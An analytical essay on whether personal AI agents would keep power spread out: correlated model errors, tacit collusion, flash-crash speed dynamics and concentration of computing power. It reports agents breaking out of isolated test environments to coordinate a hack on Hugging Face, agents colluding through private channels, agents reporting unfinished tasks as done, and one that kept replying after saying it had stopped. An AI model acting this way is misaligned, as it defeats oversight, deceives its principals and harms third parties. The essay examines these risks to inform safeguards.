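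Zuckerberg objects that restricting what people can do with AI leads towards centralisation. Wroe answers that nobody is proposing unlimited access for governments and none for individuals, and that elected governments can regulate AI without monopolising it. He seems right about narrow restrictions, since a rule that DNA suppliers must check their orders leaves people's agents free to do almost everything else. Restrictions on general ability are different, because an agent that can't do biology or write advanced software isn't much of a personal AGI, and whoever decides on the exceptions has a lot of power.

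### How many independent controllers

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, asks how many people could safely control the most powerful AI systems. He assumes that developers can make AIs that do what their owners want. If these AIs can also improve themselves, he thinks the first owner to attack would probably win, by building up strength in secret and then striking. Everyone would then have to worry about who might attack first.

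This danger can arise without an apocalyptic residual. Bostrom classes it separately as "safe first strike", where ordinary leaders have good reason to attack because the side that strikes first survives. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when both superpowers had missiles on submarines that the other side couldn't find and destroy, so either could retaliate after an attack. Herd fears that nothing will preserve the ability to retaliate in the same way among competing AGIs.

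He thinks humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He compares this to the nuclear standoff, which has lasted so far with only nine participants. If each controller has a 0.1 percent chance of launching an all-out attack in any year, the chance of at least one attack with nine controllers is 0.9 percent a year and 59 percent over a century. With a thousand controllers, it is 63 percent in the first year.

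Herd's numbers problem is therefore much worse for personal AGI than for national programmes, but only if personal agents can hide, improve themselves and win by striking first. Zuckerberg's billions of users would have agents running on rented capacity in a data centre the company controls, with few opportunities to build secret factories. Herd's argument applies to people who run open-weight models in their own large data centres, so the size of the problem depends on how many of them there are.

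## Whether personal agents err and act independently

The calculations about attackers and about Herd's controllers treated each attempt and each decision as independent. The balance-of-power argument needs a similar assumption. If Anna's agent tries to cheat Ben, Ben's agent has to notice, and it may not if the two agents share a blind spot or have agreed to work together. The fourth of the seven conditions is that people mostly err and conspire separately. Billions of personal agents might not, because they may be copies of a few base models that a few companies run.

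### A thousand guards

Suppose 1,000 agents guard a payment network, which stays safe as long as most of them are working. Each agent fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and thirty or more fail on about one day in five million. The chance that a majority fail on the same day has about 700 zeros after the decimal point.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on one base model and that a single flaw causes every failure. Nothing goes wrong on 99 days in 100, and every guard fails on the remaining day. The average is still ten failures a day, but the network is undefended three or four days a year.

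Most real cases lie somewhere in between. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes them with a model in which an agent's performance depends partly on luck that all the agents share and partly on luck of its own. Agent j gets the score

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j

where U is the shared luck, ξ_j is the agent's own, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent fails if its score is below a threshold, which is −2.33 if it fails 1 percent of the time. The number ρ is 0 when the agents share no luck and 1 when they share all of it. In a large group, a majority fails when the shared part alone is below the threshold.

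| ρ | Average failures a day | Chance that a majority fails on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | practically zero |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 100 |

Reducing ρ from 0.5 to 0.25 makes a majority failure about 300 times rarer, so even partial diversity helps a lot. Adding guards helps much less. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which studies similar models using made-up numbers, concludes that backups and better detection control only the failures that agents have separately. The risk from a shared fault remains until someone prevents the fault itself.

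The table also treats failures as random. A flaw in an AI model is often a kind of input that it handles badly, and an attacker who discovers it can use it whenever he likes. To defeat a majority of 1,000 guards, he would have to find 501 flaws if each guard had a different one, but only one if the guards were copies. Copies are easier to repair afterwards, because their developer can fix them all with one update.

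### How alike the models are

If one model is slightly better than the others, each user has a reason to choose it, so users won't necessarily spread across different models. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

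Different models often make the same mistakes, so choosing different ones also helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

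Part of this agreement may be an artefact of the tests. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that the key counts as wrong. But models may also agree because they are becoming more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites research suggesting that as models grow, their internal representations converge on the same statistical picture of reality.

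Better models can be safer even if their errors are more similar, because they also make fewer errors. Suppose two guards each miss 10 percent of intrusions and half of their misses coincide, so 5 percent of intrusions get past both. If two better guards each miss 1 percent and 90 percent of their misses coincide, only 0.9 percent get past both. The better pair is much safer, but its second guard adds little, stopping only a tenth of the intrusions that the first one misses, compared with half in the weaker pair.

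Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of different models adds. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether the second sentence followed from the first. A hundred people had also judged each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with most of them. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

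k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges of this kind one adds, the total never exceeds 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72 percent of the time, no better than its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

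People don't err independently either. On the three sets of questions Kohli used, the equivalent figures for the human annotators were 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison somewhat favours people, because their majority answer counted as correct. A model that consistently reads a sentence differently from most people may not be making a mistake.

Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models together were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

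*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how this similarity could affect people. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those people were probably unsuitable for the job, so it was right to reject them. But applicants whom the models wrongly rank low can't count on another employer to judge them differently, as they often can today.

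The evidence is weaker for questions with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer 100 such questions 50 times each. They scored similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers from different models had average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

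*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same question will look similar on this measure even if they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions made the models' answers more varied. Even so, when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river.

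Shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors when agents check each other, and there is much better evidence for shared mistakes. But that evidence comes mostly from quizzes and forecasts. Two models that misread the same law might still differ in how easily an attacker can fool them, or in whether they would help another agent deceive its principal.

### Users, instructions and memories

Most of these tests used bare models, but a personal agent would have its owner's instructions and a growing memory of the owner's life. Different owners could therefore make copies of one model behave quite differently. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf as buyers and sellers. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, and they often depended more on who had written an agent's instructions than on the information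 or code that the agents shared.

An agent's memories also affect its behaviour. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated societies that included one agent with an authoritarian personality. When researchers kept that agent's personality but gave it the memories of an ordinary agent, its scores on a personality test fell between those of the original authoritarian agent and the ordinary one. This suggests that both personality and experience shaped its behaviour. The choice of base model also had an effect. *MemBubble* (2026) investigates whether remembering a user's tastes narrows the range of answers that user gets. Even if it does, answers could still vary between users.

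The details of a personality may matter less than having one at all. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had to coordinate, and personas gave them a way to tell themselves apart. A group's particular personas made no clear difference to its performance, and more varied groups did no better than others.

All this supports Zuckerberg's assumption that agents will compete as their owners do. It is much less clear that they will fail independently, because instructions change what an agent tries to achieve more than what it can notice. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent may argue about the rent and both misread the same clause in the lease. If the clause contains a hidden instruction that exploits a weakness in their shared base model, both may obey it despite their owners' opposing interests.

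### Coordination with and without an agreement

Agents can also act together without any of them making a mistake. Suppose three hotels in a town would charge $150 a night if they competed, but their agents all charge $200. The agents may have exchanged messages and agreed on the price. They may instead have learned, without communicating, that if one cuts its price the others will too, so none does. Economists call this tacit collusion. Or the agents may all run on the same base model, which recommends $200 to any similar hotel, in which case the high price is an accident.

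Guests pay the extra $50 whatever the reason, but the remedies differ. An inspector who reads the agents' messages can discover an agreement, but will find nothing if the agents colluded tacitly or set the high price by accident. If one hotel switches to a different model, that may end an accidental high price immediately. If the agents were tacitly colluding, the new one can learn to do the same.

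In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that even simple programs can collude tacitly. The programs set prices in a simulated market and learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without exchanging messages. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs too and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices without being told to collude. Innocent-looking changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices rose.

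Shorrer also worked on an experiment that separates accidental from deliberate coordination. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, any city in the world. In one version, any valid answer was acceptable. In another, participants did better if they matched a partner they couldn't contact, and in a third, they did better if their answers differed.

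When any answer was acceptable, two copies of a model gave the same answer more often than two people did. When they were supposed to match, copies of the same model did so 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When they were supposed to differ, they matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for people. Pairing different models or giving them the personal characteristics of human participants made matches less common, but the models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing.

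Personal agents that are copies of one another may be able to settle on the same plan without sending a message that anybody could intercept. They may also crowd together when they should spread out. If a road closes, for instance, ten thousand agents may send their drivers down the same side street. The crowding is easier to fix than the silent coordination. Ballestero and colleagues found that models were better at giving different answers when they first wrote a long list of possible answers and then picked one at random.

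Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested whether agents make agreements at the expense of their own team. The agents had a shared task, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals, and two of them also got a private channel. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the private channel improved the pair's results relative to the rest of the team in 15 of the 19 models. Without that instruction, it did so in 11.

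The second result is weak evidence for what Nakamura and colleagues call "unprompted collusion". If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show an advantage by chance, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. In one of their example messages, an agent proposes that the two avoid duplicating each other's work, which is just good teamwork. Only two models had clearly more suspicious conversations with the channel than without it. Some pairs planned to collude but often didn't act on the plan.

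The results for instructed pairs are more worrying, because they suggest that a user-aligned agent will join a cartel if its principal wants it to. Zuckerberg's legal and safety limits would have to stop it. Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the private channels and checking agents' claims against independent records both significantly reduced collusion. They also found that a pair colluded much more reliably when one member controlled supplies that other agents needed, so monitoring could focus on such agents. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, so it is unclear how well agents from different developers would collude.

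### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate, isolated environments, as Greenblatt explains in a summary, but they found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to the Spanish-language summary *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

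In this incident, OpenAI wrongly treated the agents as separate because it had put them in separate places. A human plotter would find it very hard to recruit that many people. If he approached 700 and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody did would be less than one in a thousand. But if 700 agents have the same dispositions, either nearly all of them will report him or nearly none will, so approaching all of them is hardly riskier than approaching one.

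Real copies are a little less uniform than that. A comment in LessWrong's discussion of the investigation quotes the reasoning of an agent that declined to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious. That is encouraging, but refusing to join a conspiracy doesn't stop it unless the agent also warns somebody who can.

The incident is still weak evidence about agents that work for different people, because all of the agents came from one developer and took part in the same evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. None of the agents worked for anyone who stood to lose from what the others were doing. If 1,200 personal agents started planning an attack on a bank, some would belong to its customers and, unlike OpenAI's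 agents, would have a reason to object.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims, in a heading, that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own assessment, and it is no reassurance about open-weight models. Outside scrutiny was limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

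### Rival laboratories as checkers

Zuckerberg and Naam, who both favour variety among laboratories, can reply that the incident supports having more developers. An agent from a rival laboratory would have had different training and might have raised the alarm. The article accompanying Naam's interview even claims that when intelligence is plural, no single model's blind spot can compromise society.

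That helps against a flaw that only one model has. If five equally popular models guard the payment network and one fails completely, 800 of the 1,000 guards still work. It doesn't help against a flaw that all five share. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from its own company or family, so a rival's model is the better grader, though it can still approve a mistake that both models make.

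How the checkers combine their opinions also matters. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote did worse than the best model, but for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. If a single dissenting checker could trigger an investigation, society would benefit from whatever diversity there is, but there would also be false alarms. If each of 15 checkers independently objects to 5 percent of harmless actions, 54 percent of harmless actions will draw at least one objection. Someone would have to investigate them, so this method suits a few important decisions, such as whether to release a new model, much better than everyday errands.

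Cross-checking also requires laboratories to keep their models different, which one of Zuckerberg's own proposals could make harder. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that he wants legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. That protection would help smaller developers catch up and so increase the number of competing models, but a model that learns from a rival's answers may also learn the rival's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on other models' outputs is one possible reason models from different companies already resemble each other.

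A rival developer's model also needs access to an agent's actions to check them, but developers have reasons to hide both their models and their users' data from competitors. The fully private mode that Zuckerberg promises would make checking even harder.

Finally, a laboratory that finds a flaw in a rival's model needs a motive to report it. Competition provides one, because exposing a dangerous product may win customers, but it also encourages exaggeration, so a neutral party would have to verify the claim. If the laboratory discovers that its own model has the same flaw, which is fairly likely if models make similar mistakes, both companies may prefer to keep quiet.

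## Conflicts that move faster than people can respond

Even when a laboratory reports a flaw promptly, somebody has to act on the report before the flaw does much damage. The fifth of the seven conditions is that conflict between people is slow enough to correct. If Anna and Ben fall out over the saw on Saturday, one of them may apologise on Sunday, and a solicitor's letter would take at least another week. Their agents could exchange a thousand complaints, cancelled payments and reprisals while both of them are asleep.

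### How fast damage grows

Suppose the damage from a dispute doubles every d hours and people respond after T hours. By the time they respond, the damage has grown by a factor of

2^(T/d)

A dispute that doubles daily grows 8-fold if someone catches it after three days. One that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold if someone catches it after an hour, even though that response is 72 times as fast. The growth depends only on the ratio of the response time, T, to the doubling time, d. If agents made quarrels a hundred times faster, but also made mediators, courts and police a hundred times faster, this part of society would be a scaled-up version of today's.

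Damage can double only until there is nothing left to damage. Suppose a dispute between two small firms begins with a loss of $100 and could cost them at most $10 million, about 17 doublings later. The owners have two and a half weeks to stop it if the damage doubles daily, but less than three hours if it doubles every ten minutes, so a trivial dispute could bankrupt them while they sleep.

If each side answers every blow with one that is 10 percent larger, the blows double in size about every seven exchanges. That takes seven weeks for people who write to each other once a week, and seven minutes for agents that exchange a message every minute. But many disputes don't grow at all. If each blow is 10 percent smaller than the one before, all of them together never add up to more than ten times the first, at any speed. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the parties are willing to escalate,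 as language models were in some war games and not in others.

Agents could also speed up the response to a conflict. Ben's agent can apologise within a second, and his bank's software can freeze a payment at three in the morning. Financial markets have had both fast traders and automatic safeguards for years, so they are the best place to see how the two work together.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

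On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined each account's transactions in the market where the collapse started.

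That market trades E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. Prices had been falling because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the waiting offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official summary, quotes a newspaper account naming the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's selling program aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It sold the contracts in twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

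Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000. Their trading raised the market's volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If a market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, a program with a 9 percent target sells 900. If computers then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyers want to hold them.

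The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds, about nine times as fast as before. Someone who noticed the fall at 2:44 would have had a minute and a half to understand it and respond.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds. This safeguard starts when waiting orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Buyers came back and the price soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. By 3:08 the price had nearly returned to its earlier level. One recovery can't prove that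 the pause caused it, but the timing suggests that interrupting the feedback mattered more than removing the seller.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could find out why. Some then withdrew from the market altogether. With few buyers or sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed the buyers the market needed. Halting the whole E-mini market at once worked better, although the comparison is imperfect because any one share has fewer traders than the whole index.

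After the market closed, the stock exchanges and FINRA, which supervises American brokers, agreed to cancel all trades, more than 20,000 in total, made at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 levels.

None of this required anyone to break the rules or any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, so they couldn't have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was no single culprit. User alignment wouldn't have helped much, since the fund's program sold as instructed and the fast traders' programs avoided large holdings, as their owners wanted.

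### Races that last millionths of a second

High-speed trading also costs investors a little on ordinary days. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured this cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using nine weeks of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, so the researchers could see who lost each race to trade as well as who won.

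A race begins when public information changes what a share is worth while an offer at the old price is still open. The trader who made the offer tries to cancel it, and other traders try to accept it first. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 such races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's and won only because of small random variations in the exchange's computers.

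Six firms won 82 percent of the races. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and anyone who offers to buy or sell has to allow for losing them by offering everybody slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about £5 for every £100,000 traded, or around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The researchers still think that electronic trading has, on the whole, made markets cheaper to use than floor trading did, though the races waste part of that gain.

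They blame the exchange's rules rather than the traders. An exchange that handles orders one at a time as they arrive always rewards whoever is slightly faster. It could instead collect all orders that arrive within a short interval and match them together in an auction, so that being a millionth of a second faster would hardly ever matter.

Personal agents would race for anything that goes to the first valid claim, such as concert tickets, cheap flights and restaurant tables. A user who wants to approve each booking will lose the table to one who doesn't. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect the pressure to give up this approval to be widespread, because agents that act and adapt on their own will have an advantage over systems that wait for a person.

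### What a stock exchange has and an agent society may lack

E-minis all traded on one exchange, which could see every order and halt all trading at once. Investigators could later use its records to work out what each account had done. The exchange could also detect trouble automatically by watching the price, but a quarrel between two families' agents over a shared driveway has no price to watch.

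A dispute between personal agents might run through email, two banks, a social network and a court's website. Each operator would see only part of it, and none could stop the rest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls such settings "open environments", in which agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them all. One danger it describes is that oversight can be overwhelmed faster than people can intervene. If agents raise 10,000 alarms an hour and staff can examine only 100, faster alarms won't speed up the response.

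Trades are also unusually easy to reverse, since cancelling one mostly means correcting accounts. By contrast, if an agent publishes its opponent's medical records, nobody can make readers forget them. But reversing trades can also cause problems. During the 2010 crash, some trading firms worried that exchanges would cancel one half of a pair of trades and leave them holding the other half. This was one of the risks they weighed when deciding whether to keep trading, so the prospect of reversal may have driven away some buyers.

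### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former American soldier, applied the lesson of the crash to war in *Army of None* (2018). He feared a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides react to each other and escalate before any commander understands what started the fighting. He argued that war has no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading.

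He also told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computer system wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way. Petrov distrusted the warning and treated it as a false alarm. If a program had been required to retaliate within seconds, nobody would have had time to doubt it.

The comparison with trading has limits. Missiles and ships take minutes or days to arrive, and software can't start a war unless a government has let it fire weapons. Governments also have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons, whereas a trading firm that hesitates loses money every day. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems already recommend actions to commanders in battle. This keeps a person in the decision, but a commander with ten seconds to choose may do little more than agree.

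The argument fits cyberattacks best, because nothing physical has to travel. Suppose two rival shops each have an agent that automatically strikes back at whoever attacks their website. A vandal could attack one shop and make the attack look like it came from the other. By morning the two agents might have wrecked both websites, although neither owner wanted a fight.

### Failures in populations of agents

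In recent experiments with groups of agents, failures spread, but much more slowly than in the crash of 2010. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memories and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Humans started most of the agents' actions, so the experiment tested what people can get agents to do more than what agents do when left alone.

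The agents' owner shut down an agent called Flux because it seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with others. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. When someone told Flux and another agent, Ash, to respond to each other's messages with a thought and a further question, the two agents kept going for at least nine days. During that time they also designed a protocol for coordinating agents without being asked.

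That conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. It was wasteful, but there is no sign that it was doubling. In an earlier attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and sorted out the confusion by itself after about six minutes. Ash correctly diagnosed the problem in the meantime but didn't intervene.

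In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. This finding is more worrying for response times, because a principal who relies on such reports may not start responding until long after the trouble begins. Shapira and colleagues also report that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, though a laboratory study of six agents can't show how far such practices would spread among millions.

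Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had many more agents. Some appeared to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity, and the stories spread worldwide. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this the agents had done by themselves. Most of them ran on software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggests that the agent was acting on its own schedule, and a result above 1 suggests that a person kept prompting it.

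Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced. Li traced six of the site's viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments.

Li's method probably mislabels some agents. Shapira and colleagues used the same software at about the same time and found that its scheduled tasks often failed to run, which would make an autonomous agent post irregularly. But Li had a separate check after a 44-hour shutdown of the site, when owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

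*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month, found that early hostile posts significantly increased conflict in later replies. But the agents rarely escalated quarrels and tended to drop them, much like the case above in which each blow is smaller than the last. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that Riegler and Gautam gave the site a critical risk rating after finding coordinated networks of bots and attempts to manipulate other agents. Li's results suggest that people were behind much of what both groups observed.

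These agents had little to fight over, and many of them ran only a few times a day. Moltbook is therefore decent evidence that agents don't inevitably escalate conflicts, but it tells us little about what would happen if they had disputes over money every second.

### Delays, limits and halts

A rate limit makes damage double more slowly. If the damage agents do to each other doubles every seven messages, limiting them to one message an hour instead of one a minute means a doubling takes seven hours instead of seven minutes. Moltbook opened without such limits. After the platform intervened against the four busiest accounts, their share of activity fell from 32.1 to 0.5 percent, so crude controls can work well when one company runs the site. But a limit on each agent does little to restrain someone who owns many. Security researchers cited by Li found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled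 Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. For example, a bank might hold any unusual payment above $1,000 for a day, so that a customer can cancel it in the morning. The delay has to be longer than the time people need to respond, and ten minutes would be useless to someone who is asleep. Delays this long suit rare, expensive actions but are far too slow for every errand.

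Automatic halts can work within seconds, but they sometimes stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. If each of 8.3 billion personal agents set off a false alarm once every thousand days, the total would be 8.3 million a day. A rival could also trigger an agent's halt on purpose, perhaps just before an auction closes.

A halt also has to come from outside the agent. When a researcher pressed Ash to stop talking, it said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute its incoming messages.

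Competition makes all these measures harder to keep. Suppose two shops' agents compete for 100 bargains a day, each worth $10. If both agents wait for their owners' approval, each shop gets 50 bargains and earns $500. If only one waits, its shop gets 10 bargains and earns $100, while the other gets 90 and earns $700 after losing $200 to mistakes its owner would have caught. If neither waits, each shop gets 50 bargains again but loses $200 to mistakes, so it earns $300. The shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up earning $200 a day less than if both had waited.

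The shops could avoid this if the marketplace held all requests for ten minutes and then allocated the bargains by lottery, since waiting for approval would no longer put them at a disadvantage. Matching share orders in batches works the same way. Some exchanges have themselves proposed small delays, called speed bumps, so a venue doesn't always expect to lose by slowing its customers down. But Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators on whether to require anything, or what. Agents that deal with each other directly have no venue to impose a delay on both. They could agree on one themselves, but each would have to trust the other to wait or be able to check that it does.

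## Whether power stays spread out and in human hands

The sixth of the seven conditions is that power needs many people's cooperation. A stock exchange can impose a delay only because traders, engineers and courts accept its rules. A landlord who wants to empty a street needs lawyers, bailiffs and police officers, any of whom can refuse, leak the plan or do the work badly.

Agents that do this work would make people's cooperation less necessary. Even if everyone has an agent, power could then concentrate among the few people or companies with the most computing power or the best systems. People could also gradually lose control of their agents if competition rewards those who supervise them least.

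### One agent each, but unequal computing power

In the Meta letter, Zuckerberg promises that the auction for extra computing power will direct it to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people will pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. Suppose a tenant facing eviction wants 50 extra hours of computing time and can afford $2 an hour, while her landlord will pay $20 an hour for all the time on sale. The landlord gets all of it, leaving the tenant with only her free agent. If persuasiveness grows in proportion to computing power and the landlord has 49 times as much as the tenant, Tullock's formula gives her a 2 percent chance of winning an evenly balanced case.

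Advantages can also build up. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with weaker agents got slightly worse deals and hardly noticed. Suppose one man has ten times as much computing power as his neighbour and earns 20 percent a year on it, while the neighbour earns 5 percent. If both spend their earnings on more computing power, after ten years he will have 38 times as much as his neighbour.

Wealth already gives people advantages like these, so the comparison with today's society holds so far, but AGI changes the kind of help that money buys. An employer with $10 million a year can hire perhaps 200 people, and each of them can quit, go on strike or talk to a journalist. If an agent did one employee's work for $500 a year, the same budget would pay for 20,000 agents, which would refuse an order only if their training led them to.

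### What a lead is worth

A developer whose systems improve themselves might get much further ahead than any customer could. Millidge reasons that a leader can pull away for good only if its systems double in capability several times before its rivals catch up. If the lead is L and capability doubles every d, the lead is worth a factor of

2^(L/d)

Capability here means how much useful work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power.

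| Capability doubles every | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| month | 8 | 128 |
| 2 weeks | about 90 | nearly 40,000 |

A three-month lead is a modest commercial advantage if capability doubles every year, but an overwhelming one if it doubles every two weeks. A leader that gets k times as much out of each unit of computing power as everyone else can match all the others combined with 1/(1 + k) of the world's total. For a three-month lead, that share is 45 percent with yearly doubling (k is about 1.2) and about 1 percent with two-week doubling (k is about 90).

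Zuckerberg concedes in the Meta letter that a self-improving AI could in theory get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It might then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power, and become the single superintelligence he fears. He also thinks any laboratory that doesn't let its AI use substantial computing power to improve itself will fall behind.

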